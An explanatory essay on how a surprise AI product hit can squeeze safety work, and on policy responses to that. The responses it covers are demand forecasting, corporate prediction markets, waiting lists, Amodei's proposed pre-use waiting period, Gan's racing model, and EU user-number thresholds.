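Reports from users help only if the developer acts on them. In early March 2026 users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems and did not try to fix them at first, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In late April it admitted that three bugs, which its own tests had missed, had affected the program since 4 March. A developer can at least correct a product that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open model such as DeepSeek's R1, because people keep the copies they have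 downloaded.

### Regulators and safety funding

ChatGPT's popularity quickly drew governments' attention. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

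The effect on the EU's AI Act has lasted longer. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring. EU governments had begun to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT came out, but in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of these models and named ChatGPT as an example of the systems it wanted to cover.

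The final law, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A model normally falls into the stricter group because of the compute used to train it, but the Commission can also consider how many users it has. A developer whose model is unexpectedly popular could therefore face more safety duties.

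The new industry also lobbied against the rules. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the law. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models, and Mistral, a French company founded a few months after ChatGPT's launch, supported them.

In April 2023, Britain set aside £100 million for a group to work on advanced AI. That November, it turned the group into the AI Safety Institute, and the US announced a similar institute. Both institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Both survived changes of government, though in 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the US dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The institutes have given governments staff who can test models, and those staff will remain useful after interest in any one product fades.

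Companies' promises of more safety research have been less durable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitoring their models and hiring independent auditors. But Gan points out that it doesn't require them to devote any compute to safety research.

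ChatGPT's popularity doesn't fully explain these changes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, alarmed people partly because of what it could do. An open letter that month asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If GPT-4 would have drawn the same attention by itself, ChatGPT's early success gave the European Parliament six and a half months instead of three to react before its June vote.

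## What could stop a surprise hit from cutting safety time?

A rule that made every leading developer wait or test for the same length of time would probably do the most to protect safety work, because no company would fall behind by being careful. As of early December 2026, the US had no such law. A developer can improve its forecasts or start a waiting list on its own, but these measures mainly protect its own safety work and do little to slow its rivals.

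| Proposal | What it could prevent | What it would not change |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts | A hit catching its developer unprepared | Rivals' surprise at the hit |
| Waiting lists, usage caps and staged access | Customers taking chips from research | Rivals' knowledge of the demand |
| Waiting periods and minimum testing times for all | Developers gaining an advantage by rushing | The behaviour of developers outside the rule |
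| Legal duties that depend on user numbers | Neglect of safety once a product is popular | The first months after a hit |

### Forecasts that a company can score

Before each launch, staff could write down a low figure that uptake has a 10% chance of falling below, a median, and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the high figures are sound, uptake should exceed them in about two of 20 launches. If the launches were independent, luck alone would produce six or more such launches only about 1% of the time, so a company that saw six would have strong evidence that it was underestimating how big a hit could be.

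A scoring rule can also show which forecasters to trust. A 90th-percentile forecast is usually penalized 0.9 points for each user above the forecast, or 0.1 points for each user short of it. Suppose one employee's 90th-percentile forecast is 500,000 users and another's is 900,000. If a million people come, the penalties are 450,000 and 90,000. If only 100,000 come, they are 40,000 and 80,000. Over many launches, a person who gives the true 90th percentile will have the lowest average penalty. If a company loses nine times as much from a missing unit of capacity as from an unused one, these penalties are proportional to its losses, so a forecaster who scores well is also useful for planning capacity.

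A company with a realistic high estimate of demand can decide before the launch where extra chips would come from. It could promise that safety research will keep its share, but someone outside the company would need to check that it keeps the promise. OpenAI promised computing power to a safety team in 2023, and the team reportedly never received the full amount.

### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

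A company can also ask its employees to bet in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a product reaches a million users sells for 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. Google let all its employees trade on company goals, including the number of Gmail users. For questions like that, an expert such as the Gmail product manager first divided the possible outcomes into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The boundaries were therefore percentile forecasts, and prices from the first day of trading were more accurate than these forecasts. Prices were also more accurate than the experts' forecasts at Koch, where employees bet mostly on economic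 statistics, commodity prices and politics.

Ford is the strictest comparison because it already employed specialists to forecast weekly sales and used their forecasts to plan production. The market's average squared error was 25% lower than theirs, although a difference that large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.104). Squaring exaggerates the improvement. If the specialists were typically off by 10%, the market was off by about 8.7%.

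An improvement of that size would help with a routine update but would hardly matter for a surprise as large as ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff were already betting against one another. A betting market can combine what employees know, but in 2022 nobody at OpenAI knew how much the public would like a chatbot.

Traders in Google's internal markets were too optimistic overall, mainly about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no statistically significant optimism in the markets on demand. People who worked on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Other well-informed employees bet against them and earned more. A market limited to the launch team would not have those employees to correct its optimism, but a company that wants to keep a new model secret can't let everyone trade. Google left some projects out of its markets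 to keep them secret.

The biases in Google's markets and in Ford's sales-forecasting markets faded as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones dropped out. Ford's traders could learn from a new result every week, but a developer with five or six flagship launches a year would give its traders far less practice.

Managers may also not want to hear the forecasts. At Google, employees in a prediction market bet heavily that the company would not fill a senior post that had been open for six quarters. An executive told staff that the betting had made managers rethink the search, and they filled the post that quarter. But the companies that ran such markets had discontinued them despite their accuracy, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out, according to the blog post *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015).

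Even a perfect private forecast would not stop a hit from surprising rivals. Publishing the forecast before the launch would remove some of the surprise, but it could start the rush earlier by showing rivals how large the market is. Publishing it a year after the launch would avoid that problem and still let outsiders check whether developers tend to underestimate demand.

### Letting users in gradually

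Waiting lists and usage caps stop new customers from taking chips away from research. Suppose a developer can serve 1 million people without using its research compute, and 3 million want to join. If it can add capacity for 250,000 more each week, it can admit everyone within eight weeks. Some people will go to a competitor rather than wait, which is why companies dislike waiting lists.

Rivals can still see demand when a developer uses a waiting list. Two million names on a list are nearly as good evidence of a large market as 2 million users, though they may exaggerate demand if people join several lists at once. When OpenAI paused sales of its $200 plan in September 2026, news coverage of the pause publicized how popular Astra was.

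Developers also restrict access to gain time for safety. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Staged release gained OpenAI some time, but about six months after the announcement two graduate students published their own model, as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI also had no paying customers waiting for GPT-2, so it lost little by waiting.

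Anthropic had much more to lose when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations in April 2026. Scientific American reports that sceptics see the company's dramatic warnings as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while it keeps racing to build it. Because Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring, it is hard to tell how much business it gave up for safety. When a company describes a model as too dangerous to release, rivals also learn how good it is, which could make them hurry.

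*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the pause is to last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. Tying a release to a result instead of a date removes one reason to cut testing short. But Anthropic sets the standard itself and could lower it if a competitor released a hit.

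### Making every developer wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would slow all the leading developers. The law would include a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

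Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. Parekh reports that for 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the state of the art, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

The effect of a legally required wait would depend on which models count as much more capable. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be 15 to 23% of the roughly 13 months that Anthropic's last complete generation of models took. If every flagship counted, the wait would be about as long as the typical 70 days between Anthropic's flagships in 2026, and researchers would often be unable to use a model until its successor was nearly ready. These figures overstate the slowdown in development, because researchers could keep using older models.

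The waiting period would not by itself guarantee longer tests before a public release. A developer rushing to answer a rival's hit could sell a new model to customers on day 20 while its own researchers were still waiting to use it. Other parts of Amodei's plan would protect testing more directly by requiring companies to assess the risks when they start training a model or using it internally, and by letting government or licensed outside testers block a release.

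A fixed minimum testing time would be easier to enforce, because an inspector needs to check only two dates. But a company could meet the minimum with poor tests, or never test for longer than the minimum. A rule that lets testers block a release avoids these problems, as long as nobody can pressure them to finish early.

To enforce a wait, a government also has to find out what researchers are doing with a model inside the company. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.

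### Why a common rule would work better

In Gan's model of three racing developers, the common rule that maximises their joint profits would also break the link between demand and speed. Nobody gains on a rival under the rule, so a larger prize gives no reason to loosen its limit on capability research:

| Prize as a share of the developers' combined value | Probability of catastrophe if they race | Probability under the common rule |
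|---|---|---|
| 25% | 49% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 75% | 81% | 6% |

A surprise hit that raised the prize would therefore make a race more dangerous, but development under the common rule would stay as safe as before. In practice, though, more valuable products would give companies more money and more reason to lobby against the rule.

The rule in the table is extreme: it cuts capability research to 0.06% of compute. If the rule were allowed to delay development by at most a year, the best limit would be 7.7% of compute and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%. Amodei's waiting period is looser still, because it restricts how researchers use a new model rather than how much compute they have.

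The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In Gan's model, they would have as much to gain from speeding up as before. If the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the developers would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. The 54% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes developers leave no compute for customers, whom real developers need for revenue.

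### What one careful developer can achieve

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction if all three obeyed the rule. If the prize for winning is small compared with what each developer keeps without winning, rivals speed up when one developer slows down slightly.

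Anthropic began a real test of restraint in November 2026, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also said he could extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). More than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people in capability research, are moving to safety and security work.

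Investors did not seem to mind the measures. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and investors may have been pleased by the prospect of rules that suit Anthropic. Amodei also described the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival's next product took its customers.

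Amodei thinks that one company's good example has more influence than it has in a model like Gan's. He writes that when one of Anthropic's responsible practices attracts new recruits, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The developers in Gan's model don't compete for staff, so the model leaves this effect out. But the only evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account, and he concedes that the leading company has the most influence and that its lead also speeds up the field.

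Companies could agree to slow down, but they might break competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that regulators could treat joint safety measures as illegal restrictions on output, and that even a small chance of prosecution may discourage companies from trying. A pause that delays a product can look much like a cartel holding back supply. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research. If Congress imposed a waiting period, companies would avoid much of the problem because they would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

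### Objections to common rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and smaller companies can't. If an audit cost $20 million, for example, it would take about 0.02% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 but all the revenue of a company that earned $20 million a year.

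Sacks was also worried about the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei's plan addresses much of that concern because it would apply only to companies at or near the leading edge, but it would raise the cost of joining the leaders. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download and alter them.

Keeping newcomers out might make AI development safer. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers and 75% with three. So the rules could reduce racing even if Sacks is right that they would protect the largest companies. Customers would probably face higher prices and less choice as a result.

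In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that delays everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage, so the leader gives up less than it seems to. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to write the rules, but it doesn't show that delaying everyone equally would fail.

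A US law also would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that delayed progress by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a series of such waits could use up all of it.

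### Duties that depend on the number of users

Some European laws already impose safety duties on products once they become popular. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess the risks of its service every year and before adding any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must also reduce the risks and pay for independent audits.

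ChatGPT's search feature passed the threshold in 2025. OpenAI reported an average of about 41 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March and about 120 million for the six months to September. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The extra duties begin four months after a designation, so a product can be above the threshold for a year or more before they apply, while Google took less than four months to respond to the original ChatGPT.

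The Act's duties also fall on the company with the hit, whereas the worry about racing mostly concerns its rivals. A competitor with few European users could cut its tests to catch up without violating the Act. The Act mainly covers harms such as illegal content, threats to elections and damage to children's well-being, so even a designated company would not have to test whether a model could escape its control.

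The AI Act covers more of the dangers that worry safety researchers, and it also lets the Commission consider user numbers. It presumes that a model has a wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the leading developers' flagship models already fall under the law's stricter rules, because training them took more than 10^25 calculations. A surprise hit would therefore add duties mainly for a developer whose popular model took less computation than that to train.
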